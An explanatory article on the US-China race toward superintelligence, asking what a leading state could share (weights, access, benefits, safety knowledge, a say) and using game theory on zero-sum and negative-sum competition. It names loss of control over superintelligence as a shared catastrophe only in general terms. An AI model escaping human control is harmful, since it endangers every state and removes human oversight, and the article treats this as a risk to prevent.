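# Whether states racing to build superintelligence would share it, and how zero-sum and negative-sum views shape the race

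## The race to superintelligence and what there is to share

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Nobody has built it. Companies in the United States and China are working on systems that could lead to it, and their governments treat those systems as strategic assets. They fund some of the work, restrict some of it, and could one day take it over. Many people who follow the race expect that whichever state builds superintelligence first will keep it for itself. Whether they are right depends on what that state would have and how much of it the state could share without giving up the rest.

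### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually seen as a step toward superintelligence. It generally means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, but definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AI to match the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington-based Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Looser definitions allow people to declare sooner that AGI has arrived, and a few writers already say it has.

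In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts put a 50 percent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner, within a decade. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal thinks superintelligence could be three to five years away if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. Many AI company leaders believe this improvement will continue, though some researchers doubt it.

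AGI and superintelligence are often discussed together because AGI could do AI research. If AI systems can design better AI systems, which then design better ones again, the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineers rely on coding agents, though they also give the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything. The speed of progress affects how much a small lead matters in the race. If both sides improve at the same steady pace, a country that is six months behind stays six months behind, but if progress feeds on itself, a six-month lead could mean that one country has superintelligence and the other doesn't.

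The prize that worries people most is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have given a state this advantage in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them. The United States and China can already do each other terrible harm with nuclear weapons, but neither dominates the other. To give one of them dominance, a superintelligence would have to neutralise the other's nuclear weapons, and analysts disagree about whether it could. Some fear that it could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence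 devised them.

Building AGI also wouldn't automatically make a state powerful. The state would need to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, military strength or influence. Analysts at CNAS think turning AGI into power this way could sometimes be unworkable. They describe five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, one of which is loss of control over the AI, which could ruin the country that built it. A decisive strategic advantage may still be possible, but the claim that the first state to build AGI could dominate all others needs its own argument.

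### Who is racing, and where they stand in late 2026

In the United States, private companies do most of the racing. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of AI innovation. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The government influences the companies more through its power to forbid and punish than through funding. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a much larger role for the state through a programme to acquire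 AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

In China, too, companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba build some of the most important models. Their interests do not always match the state's, but Segal sees little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party is in command. The party sets long-term strategy and, through a policy of "military-civil fusion", speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Whether the United States would share superintelligence is therefore a less straightforward question than whether China would, because the American government may not control it.

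The American lead is narrow. Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead, the New York Times reported in September (Volz and Metz, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent on performance tests, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures need not conflict, because a few percent on a test can take months to make up.

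Rankings also change from month to month. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

The Americans are much further ahead in computing power. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable American advantage. Segal put the US share of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the banks of chips that train and run AI, at about 75 percent as of May 2025 and China's at 15 percent, though these figures are now rather old. US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Washington has been inconsistent, however, and has for instance allowed Nvidia's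 H200 chips into China under certain conditions.

The two countries may not be racing toward the same thing. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. CNAS takes the more mixed view that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Still, Chinese companies are plainly trying to match the best American models, which could bring them close to superintelligence even if they don't believe in it.

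### Five things a state could share

Sharing superintelligence could mean sharing any of several things. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides the sharing of AI's benefits into sharing resources, access and profits. A somewhat different division suits a race between states: technical knowledge, access, benefits, safety knowledge and a say in decisions.

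Technical knowledge is what a rival would need to build or run the system, including the training methods and the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the finished product. A developer that releases open weights, as several Chinese companies do, lets anyone with enough computing power run the model, but users have no vote on what the developer builds next or whether it publishes again. Developers can also share only part of their technical knowledge. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences but only sometimes released the code.

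Access means using a model that its owner hosts. The user sends requests over the internet and receives answers, while the weights stay on the owner's computers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes this from deep access to the model itself, which companies may refuse in order to protect proprietary information. So a state can let foreigners use its system every day without sharing the technical knowledge behind it. It can also cut off their access, which leaves them more dependent on it than if they had a copy of the weights.

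However, access to a model can also give away some of the knowledge behind it. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, which gives it some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. ABC News reported that the United States has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. A leader in the race that wanted to keep its methods secret might therefore have to be careful even about selling access to its models' answers.

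Benefits are what the system produces, such as income or medicines. A state could sell or give away a cancer drug that its AI had designed without giving anyone else access to the AI. States can have practical reasons to share benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security agreements, finds that such agreements often offer participating states clear benefits as an incentive to join or remain.

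Safety knowledge is knowledge of how to keep a system under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, even while the two countries competed in nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to superintelligence, since no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of it. But some safety information may also help people misuse a system, or may expose a company's secrets. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes a tentative scheme for handling this problem at the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that work on the risks of advanced AI. Its three tiers are "no brainers" that both institutes would gain by sharing with their foreign counterparts, a grey area, and "high trust"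 information that they would probably do better to withhold.

A say in decisions is influence over how fast development goes, what the system is for and who may use it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, shows how a state could have such a say without technical knowledge. Member states would help decide the direction of AI and receive a share of its benefits, but they might never see the consortium's internal research. Today it is far more common to have access without a say, as anyone who pays for a chatbot does.

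Whether states would share superintelligence is therefore five separate questions, and a state could answer them differently for different partners. A leading state that gave nobody its model weights might still sell access to its allies, send medicines to the whole world and explain its safety methods even to its main adversary.

### Secrecy and exclusivity

Refusing to share technical knowledge can mean secrecy, where rivals do not know how the technology works or perhaps that it exists, or exclusivity, where they know how it works but cannot use it. A patent gives exclusivity without secrecy, because the inventor publishes the method and the law forbids others to use it. Bostrom observes that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives companies competing to hire them a reason to give up trade secrecy, though not necessarily patents.

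Patents do little to stop one state from using another's inventions, but restricting access to chips can have a similar effect to a patent. Bostrom argues that if everybody had the same algorithms, the main remaining differences would be in computing power and data. A Chinese laboratory could read every American paper on a new method and still lack the hardware to apply it at full scale. The American restrictions on chips are an attempt to keep the use of such methods exclusive, and to the extent that they work, they can do so even when the methods aren't secret.

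Keeping a method secret does not guarantee that only one state will have it. A rival may discover it independently, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues also think a rival would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it were evident that the leader's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, so the leader might want to hide its system's existence even if nobody could copy it. CNAS allows that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so hiding it might be feasible. Rendall and colleagues have not yet seen either country adopt the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

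### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Much of the literature on the race uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice, here usually a state. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player overall, so it can reflect safety and prestige as well as money.

Suppose two states have each found a different method for keeping AI under control, and each can publish its method or withhold it. A state that publishes lowers its own payoff by 1 because it gives up some of its lead, but raises it by 2 because the method makes an accident in the rival's laboratories, which would harm everyone, less likely. The rival gains 3 because it gets a useful method without having to develop it. These numbers are only illustrative. Each cell of the table lists the first state's payoff first.

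| | Second state publishes | Second state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First state publishes | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| First state withholds | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the second state publishes, the first gets 4 by publishing and 3 by withholding. If the second state withholds, the first gets 1 by publishing and 0 by withholding. Publishing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives the first state more whatever the second does. The second state faces the same payoffs, so both publish. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

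Now suppose the loss from publishing rises from 1 to 3, because the method reveals more about how to build the system. Publishing then leaves each state 1 worse off overall, whatever the other does. Both withhold and get 0, which is again a Nash equilibrium, although each would get 2 if both published. Some games have several equilibria and no dominant strategy. For example, drivers are equally safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so each driver's best choice depends on what the others do.

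A table like this treats a country as a single decision-maker. The "United States" stands for a president, a Congress, a Pentagon and several companies that disagree with one another, and Segal considers it an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI. The simplification is often worth making, but it can hide the fact that different people may make the decisions to race and to share.

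In international relations theory, a security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and those states respond in kind.

The race raises three questions. Would a country that led in superintelligence share any of the five things, and with whom? Is each side's gain the other's loss in the contest between the United States and China, or could both gain or both lose? Can two rivals that distrust each other agree on how to keep AI under human control?

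## Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum competition

People who think the United States and China cannot both gain from the AI race usually see it as zero-sum, a contest in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. A positive-sum interaction leaves the sides better off in total, and a negative-sum one leaves them worse off in total. Open University's *Forms of interdependence*, which applies these terms to relations between states, notes that a positive-sum deal can still have a loser, as long as the other side gains more than the loser loses. The winner may then have to compensate the loser to get a deal. One side can also gain from a negative-sum contest. Arms races are often negative-sum because both sides can spend heavily and end up no safer.

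The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics defines a two-player game as zero-sum when the players' payoffs, u and v, satisfy u + v = 0 for every combination of choices they could make. If both players prefer even one outcome to another, the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, anything that helps one player hurts the other equally, so they have nothing to cooperate about. Two states in such a game would have no reason to negotiate, because no agreement could leave both better off.

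The total does not have to be zero. If two companies' market shares always add up to 100 percent, one can gain share only if the other loses it, and game theorists call the contest constant-sum. The forum post *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that a contest can be fully adversarial even without a constant total. Its example is John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties first threaten what they will do if talks fail and then make their demands. If they are certain to reach a deal that wastes nothing, the threats affect only who gets more from it. Two states might therefore compete ruthlessly before a negotiation that would benefit both.

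### A worked example

Suppose two states race to build superintelligence, each with an even chance of winning. The winner gets +10 and the loser −10, compared with 0 for each today. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 0, and the two payoffs add up to zero whoever wins.

Now suppose a mutual race also carries a 30 percent chance of a common disaster, meaning a catastrophe, such as loss of control over AI, that harms the side that caused it and its rivals alike. The disaster costs each state 20. If it doesn't happen, each still has even odds of winning, so each expects

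0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10)) = −6.

The expected total is −12, so the race is negative-sum even though one state still wins 70 percent of the time. In this example, any chance of disaster would make the total negative, because the winner's gain and the loser's loss cancel out.

Finally, suppose mutual restraint is worth +4 to each state, perhaps because both get useful AI a little later and more safely. Restraint is then a positive-sum option with a total of +8, and it leaves each state 10 points better off than it would expect to be if both raced.

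Even a state that was certain to win unless disaster struck would do worse by racing in this example. It would expect 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10 = +1 from the race, compared with 4 from restraint. Racing would be better for it only if the chance of disaster were below 20 percent. All these numbers are invented, and people who disagree about racing may disagree only about what the real ones are. The example also leaves out what happens if one state holds back while the other races, which affects whether restraint would last.

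Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, objects that any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and that dividing it is always zero-sum. If two states split a dollar, one can get more only if the other gets less. The division is indeed zero-sum, and the two states in the example could well argue over whether to split their 8 points 4–4 or 5–3. But both would prefer either split to the −6 they expect from racing. Similarly, in climate negotiations, the more China cuts its emissions, the less the United States has to cut, but both countries could benefit from a deal. A zero-sum argument over how to divide the gains can still prevent a positive-sum agreement.

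### Rivalry, single winners and the prisoner's dilemma

Rivalry alone does not make a contest zero-sum, because two states can each want to win and still both want to avoid a disaster. A race does need rivals, however. Tomasik (2013) observes in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

The total also depends on whose payoffs it includes. Tomasik notes that competition between businesses makes the companies worse off and their customers better off. A price war between AI companies could therefore be negative-sum for the companies but positive-sum for the companies and their users together. Tomasik doubts that a race to build general AI hastily would benefit outsiders in the same way.

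Winner-takes-all contests can also be mistaken for zero-sum ones. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one side could win a race to superintelligence, but the payoffs could still add up to more or less than zero. If the winner gained 10 and the loser stayed where it was, the total would be +10. If each side had also spent 7 on the race, the total would be −4.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) applies it to arms races and scores the outcomes for each state from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Two states that both refrain from arming get 3 each, and two that both arm get 2 each. The total falls from 6 to 4, so the game is not zero-sum, though people sometimes call it that because each side has a reason to exploit the other. Both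 states would gain from an arms control agreement if each could be sure of catching the other's cheating in time.

### Relative gains

A state's relative gains are what it gains compared with what its rival gains. One way to represent a concern for them is to write a state's utility, its overall valuation of an outcome, as

utility = own payoff − w × rival's payoff.

The weight w measures how much the state minds its rival doing well. At w = 0 the state cares only about its own payoff, and at w = 1 it cares only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's. If both states have the same w and their original payoffs are x and y, their utilities are x − wy and y − wx, which add up to (1 − w)(x + y). At w = 1 this sum is always zero, so any two-player game becomes zero-sum. The table applies the formula to the worked example.

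| Outcome for a state | Own payoff, rival's payoff | Utility at w = 0 | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 10, −10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Defeat | −10, 10 | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Common disaster | −20, −20 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Mutual restraint | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual race, on average | −6, −6 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

At w = 1, a state is indifferent between mutual restraint and a disaster that ruins both countries, because neither outcome puts it ahead. Probably no government thinks this way, but a much smaller w can still make racing attractive to a state that expects to win. A state that is certain to win unless disaster strikes expects +1 from the race, while its rival expects 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (−10) = −13. Its utility is therefore 1 + 13w from racing and 4 − 4w from restraint, so racing becomes better once w exceeds about 0.18. Rendall and colleagues quote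 a warning that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Some models of the AI race include a related measure, enmity, which is how bad a rival's safe victory is for a player.

### How much states care about the gap

In the late 1980s, two schools of political scientists, realists and liberal institutionalists, began a long argument about whether a concern for relative gains prevents states from cooperating. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no world government protects them. Liberal institutionalists accept that this condition, called anarchy, makes cooperation harder, but think that international institutions can help. Grieco (1988), a realist, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. According to Grieco,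 a state's main aim in any relationship is to stop others from gaining in relative capability, so it may turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

Grieco expressed this as a formula in which a state subtracts k times the gap in payoffs from its own payoff. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) found that the formula could contradict Grieco's argument. If a deal gives a state 25 and its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the state accepts a deal that Grieco would expect it to refuse. Grieco's formula is also equivalent to the one above with w = k/(1 + k), which is about 0.41 here and stays below 1 however large k gets. So even in this realist formula, a concern for relative gains reduces the common interest in a positive-sum deal but does not eliminate it.

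Lieshout also criticised Grieco for neglecting what happens if there is no deal. A state might dislike an alliance that benefits its partner far more, but still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same reasoning could apply to an agreement that reduced the risk of losing control of AI.

Stein thinks states judge their military power relative to their rivals', and points to early 1961, when American estimates of the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles ranged from the Navy's 200 to the Air Force's 600–800. The United States had the same number of missiles whichever estimate was right, but needed to know the Soviet number to tell whether it was ahead. Stein argues that if both sides in an arms race look only at the difference between their payoffs, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes zero-sum. If each side gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual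 arming, the difference is 0 either way, so neither side sees any benefit in an agreement.

The 1961 example doesn't prove that states care only about the difference. Americans had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles simply because the missiles could kill them. Stein acknowledges that one can always restate competitive judgments as judgments about a state's own interests, and concludes that relative concerns make cooperation less likely but still possible.

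Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, replied to the realists by linking states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. Earlier work had generally attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, changing the constraints can change how much states worry about relative gains and whether they can cooperate. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, argues that a state might worry about a rival's gains even if it has no inherent wish to outdo anyone, because territory the rival gains today can add to its military strength tomorrow. In AI, the gap between states should matter more if the leader can turn its advantage into usable military power, and less if nuclear deterrence still protects the state that is behind.

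In another reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but finds that the obstacle weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives a state 2 and its partner 3, and the state compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. If the partner is the only other state, the first state falls behind by 1. If a third state gains nothing, the others' average gain is 1.5 and the first state comes out ahead by 0.5. With ten states, eight of which gain nothing, it comes out ahead by about 1.7. Refusing the deal would keep it from falling behind its partner, but would also give up an advantage over the other states.

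In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with another proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. Mosher later argued, in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System* (2003), that the existing analysis of larger numbers of states still rested on two inaccurate assumptions.

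For AI, the strength of the realists' concern depends largely on whether the United States and China compare themselves with the whole world or mainly with each other. If the state in the example put 80 percent of the weight on its partner and the rest on countries that gained nothing, it would compare its gain of 2 with a weighted average of 2.4 and might refuse the deal, however many other countries there were. Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states are the most central. Because two countries are so far ahead in AI, the concern is probably stronger here than in a trade negotiation among dozens of similar countries. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, so their effect on the AI race also depends on which game it resembles.

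### Which label fits which part of AI

Military advantage is zero-sum in the narrow sense that one side can be ahead only if the other is behind, but security isn't, because both sides can become less safe at once. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. They also worry that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. If a military AI race makes war more likely in these ways, it is probably negative-sum. But some uses of AI could help both sides, for example by monitoring arms control agreements or making miscalculation less likely.

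Market share is constant-sum because shares always total 100 percent, but revenue is not. If American companies have 60 percent of a market worth $100 billion, they earn $60 billion. If the market grows to $200 billion and their share falls to 55 percent, they earn $110 billion. A government that measures success in AI by market share would count this as a loss, even though its companies earn more. Stein noticed economists making this mistake about manufacturing when they worried about America's falling share of world exports, although those exports had grown dramatically.

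Medical discovery is the clearest positive-sum case. A cancer drug works equally well for American and Chinese patients, and treating one patient doesn't make it less effective for another. The two countries could still compete over patent income and prestige, and similar biological knowledge might help someone make a weapon. More generally, Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid economic growth from AI could ease international tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, if physical resources don't limit the growth.

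Losing control of a superintelligence would be a disaster for every state, and is therefore negative-sum. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase this risk by leaving less time and money for safety research. Even states that are zero-sum rivals over military rank would all gain by preventing a loss of control.

Competition for military rank and market share is zero-sum, and so perhaps is competition for a decisive strategic advantage, if one is attainable. The whole race would be zero-sum only if a common disaster were impossible and restraint brought no benefit, or if both governments cared only about the gap between them. Even a clear victory need not be zero-sum, because the loser's −10 in the worked example assumes that the winner shares very little. If the winner gave up 3 of its 10 points to share medicines and income, and this raised the loser from −10 to +2, both would be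 better off than they are today.

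## The argument that the first state to have superintelligence would keep it to itself

Many people doubt that the winner of the race would share any of its gains. Their case has five premises:

1. Superintelligence gives the state that has it a very large advantage over other states.
2. The advantage depends on other states not having it.
3. The state expects its rivals to use superintelligence against it if they get it.
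4. Once the state has shared superintelligence, it cannot take it back or confine it to harmless uses.
5. The state controls the system and can keep it from others.

If all five are true, a state that cares about its own security will keep superintelligence to itself.

Several writers each make part of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring complete dominance and that the United States must get it before China. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) used interviews with more than 100 specialists to study how a government-backed project might succeed. They conclude that superintelligence "must be built by, secured in, and controlled from America". Tomasik calls building AI "the ultimate arms race", arguing that whoever builds it first can take over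 the world. A forum post, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, breaks the related case for racing into premises, beginning with whether AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.

### How large the advantage would be

Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, who might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

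But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss whether AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate, for instance by disabling the networks that command its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do this with sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If it did, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the leader could soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute or annex territory. But the commentators are not sure that AI could defeat deterrence.

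James Fearon thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI very probably would not let a state dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) uses the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. North Korea's nuclear weapons still make it quite safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not persuaded it to stop building more. Fearon argues that conflicts between major powers used to be like wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill, but nuclear weapons have made them more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

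A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the plan would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker would still be risking its cities on an estimate it could not test. Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack on command networks to be temporary, and thinks states could isolate those networks more thoroughly. Against missile defences, a state could use decoys, missiles that change course at random, or smuggled bombs. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively.

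Not everyone finds such countermeasures reassuring. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a capability nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon answers that if people may imagine any power the laws of physics allow, they can't discuss policy sensibly, and that racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a power. This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't show that a wonder weapon is impossible.

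Fearon's countermeasures, such as moving submarines and hiding warheads, could take years, and an intelligence explosion might leave only months. But the leading state would also need time to build the sensors, drones and interceptors that its superintelligence had designed. A rival with well-protected nuclear forces would therefore probably keep its ability to retaliate for some time, and the leading state could not count on dominating it. Countries without nuclear weapons would have no such protection. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

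A smaller advantage would give a state less reason for secrecy. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* bases this conclusion on how quickly armies adapt to each other in war, which makes the benefit of moving first smaller than people expect. But a government that believed Aschenbrenner's account would guard its system closely even if Fearon was right.

### Whether the advantage depends on a monopoly

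A leading state that shared AGI would lose its military superiority, though sharing could leave states fairly safe from one another. Fearon guesses that defenders would benefit most if several states had AGI, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Widespread hacking might also make every government less confident that a complicated attack would work.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a technology is more useful the more widely people can deploy it, so a small group that invents something normally profits by selling or leasing it to everyone else. In war, the harm from strengthening the enemy may outweigh the income. Even then, Christiano expects members of coalitions to share with one another until at most a handful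 of competing factions are left. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power, even though writing might have looked like a good technology for that purpose.

A state that wants to deter its rivals would have to reveal some of what its system can do, though not how it works, because rivals can't be deterred by capabilities they don't know about. But some capabilities would lose their value once known. If a state announced that it could break into a rival's command network, for example, the rival would isolate the network. The leading state would therefore do best to reveal the capabilities its rivals couldn't counter and hide the ones they could.

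Giving away benefits might cost a secure leader very little. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. An economy growing by 20 percent a year could make up for giving away 1 percent of its output in about 20 days. Although Aschenbrenner is a leading advocate of winning the race, he recommends that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for nonproliferation and safety rules. But the offer would preserve a monopoly, since countries that accepted it would have to give up building superintelligence of their own.

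### Rivals, allies and the fear of hostile use

Offensive realists expect states to fear each other, whatever their governments are like, because no state can ever be sure of another's intentions. They hold that the safest course is to become as powerful as possible. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies this theory to AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello's chapter for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy. A government that thought this way would see sharing superintelligence as giving other states a chance to rule its country. The theory is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "common good principle", which Tinnirello quotes and which would permit superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity".

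Aschenbrenner's fear is more specific and rests on the Chinese Communist Party's record, including its mass surveillance and its detention of Uyghurs. China may have a similar fear of the United States. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out arguments for and against the claim that, if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power.

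A leading state's fear of its rivals can also be a reason to share. A rival that expects to lose everything might attack data centres while it still can, and Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent such attacks. However, fear may be less dangerous than this suggests. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes evidence, collected by Jacquelyn Schneider from experiments and wargames, that anger and overconfidence are more likely than fear to make people strike first.

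The premise mostly fails for allies. The United States does not expect Britain or Japan to attack it, and Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to lead the race. A leader might still refuse to share with an ally that has poor security, competes with it commercially or could one day elect an unfriendly government. In 1946 the United States used the McMahon Act to end nuclear cooperation even with Britain, its wartime partner. But a leader can reduce some of the risks of sharing with allies by choosing its partners and what it gives them.

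The premise also fails for knowledge that mainly prevents accidents. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage sees common ground between the United States and China here, because a loss of control over AI in either country would be bad for both. Each would also generally prefer that the other's nuclear weapons be secure. Brundage thinks both might even gain if each protected its AI well against theft, since neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal it.

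### What a state can take back

A state that gives away a model's weights cannot recall them, because the recipient can copy them. If the state instead hosts the model and lets others use it, it can end their access at any time, but it cannot take back what they have already learned, such as the design of a weapon, or a model they have trained on the hosted model's answers. A cautious leading state would therefore care about what a rival could do with a few months of access.

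Hosted access is safer for the leader but less valuable to everyone else because the leader can withdraw it. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if developers can abandon it. Suppose a leader offers its rival access on condition that the rival stops its own programme. The rival might reasonably refuse, because the leader could end the service once the rival had fallen behind. To persuade the rival, the leader would have to offer something harder to withdraw.

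Control over chips might offer a compromise. Brundage describes making access to advanced chips conditional on safety rules, with remote off-switches for use if a country breaks the rules. If the switches worked, a leader could lend a country computing power without giving it up permanently. This approach would work much less well for model weights, because a recipient with enough chips of its own could copy the model onto them.

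Some things are easier than others for a state to share without enabling harmful uses. A finished cancer drug is fairly safe to share, but a system that answers any question about biology is not. Fearon considers biotechnology an especially hard case because wide access probably has enormous benefits and forbidden work would be hard for monitors to spot.

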